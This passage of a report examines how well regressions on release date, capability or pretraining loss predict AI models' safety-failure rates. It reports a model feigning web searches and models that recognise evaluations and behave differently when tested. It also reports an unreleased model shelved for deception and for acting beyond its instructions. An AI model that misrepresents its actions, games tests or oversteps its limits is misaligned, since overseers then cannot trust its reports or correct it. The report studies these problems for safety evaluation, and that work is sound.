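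In OpenAI's data, models starting with GPT-5.1 sometimes used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. A regression on GPT-5 and its predecessors would have had no category for this new failure. The simulation revealed the behaviour when Williams and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.1 in retrospect, but for GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. This was its largest error, which they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

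### Models that behave differently in tests

All regressions on test results assume that a failure in a test means the same thing for every model. This assumption becomes more doubtful as models get better at recognizing tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 99–100% of records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5% of records from real conversations. In two groups of alignment evaluations, the model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use.

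METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found a similar trend. Its *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

Suppose every model breaks a rule on 10% of real requests. The weakest of the eight never recognizes a test, and each further unit of capability lets a model recognize another 10% of the test prompts and behave perfectly on them. The measured failure rate then falls from 10% for the weakest model to 3% for the strongest, and the fitted line predicts 2.4% at capability 10, about a quarter of the real rate. Adding test prompts would make this prediction more precise but would not correct it. Prompts from real conversations are better because models are less likely to recognize them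 as tests. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing a test almost as rarely as in actual use.

### A trend that broke in 2026

Even a long, smooth trend can change suddenly. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, it falls by 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell in the previous four years. Extrapolating the old trend would give a fall of less than 0.02 over the same nine months.

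The cause of the break matters when predicting other developers' models. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong comment, nostalgebraist points out that progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025. If so, a single date trend for all developers would have been wrong for each of them at different times.

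Some other measures show no break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that a single straight line best fitted one of its four capability metrics. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reports a METR note on why two capability indexes had not broken trend when OpenAI's loss did. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

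Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. Jared Kaplan (Anthropic's chief science officer, not the Kaplan of the two-stage method) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A regression on loss would predict about the same failure rate for both.

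None of these measures counts safety failures, but a break in progress still affects predictions of them. An evaluator who uses release date as the predictor gets no warning of the break, because the next model comes only a few months after the last. If the predictor is capability, the interval widens. Suppose progress becomes seven times as fast, so that the ninth model in the example has a capability of 15 instead of 9. The 90% interval then grows from a factor of 7 above or below the estimate to a factor of 20, which is still too narrow if the relationship between capability and failure rate also changes.

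### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. The company said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

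This model was newer and more capable, and came from a developer with a long record, but it failed the developer's own tests. Anyone extrapolating from a trend of safer generations would have expected it to pass. The case is only a rough test of extrapolation, because the reports give no failure rates and a model can miss a company's standard without being worse than its predecessor. But OpenAI found the problem by testing the model, and probably would not have found it from the model's features alone.

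Shelved models also distort the data for later predictions. Suppose a developer withholds any model whose log failure rate is more than one standard deviation above the line, about one model in six. If the true spread is 0.8, the geometric mean failure rate of the released models is about 20% below that of all models, and their spread is only 0.63. An evaluator who fits a regression to released models and applies it to one still under development will predict a failure rate that is too low, with an interval that is too narrow.
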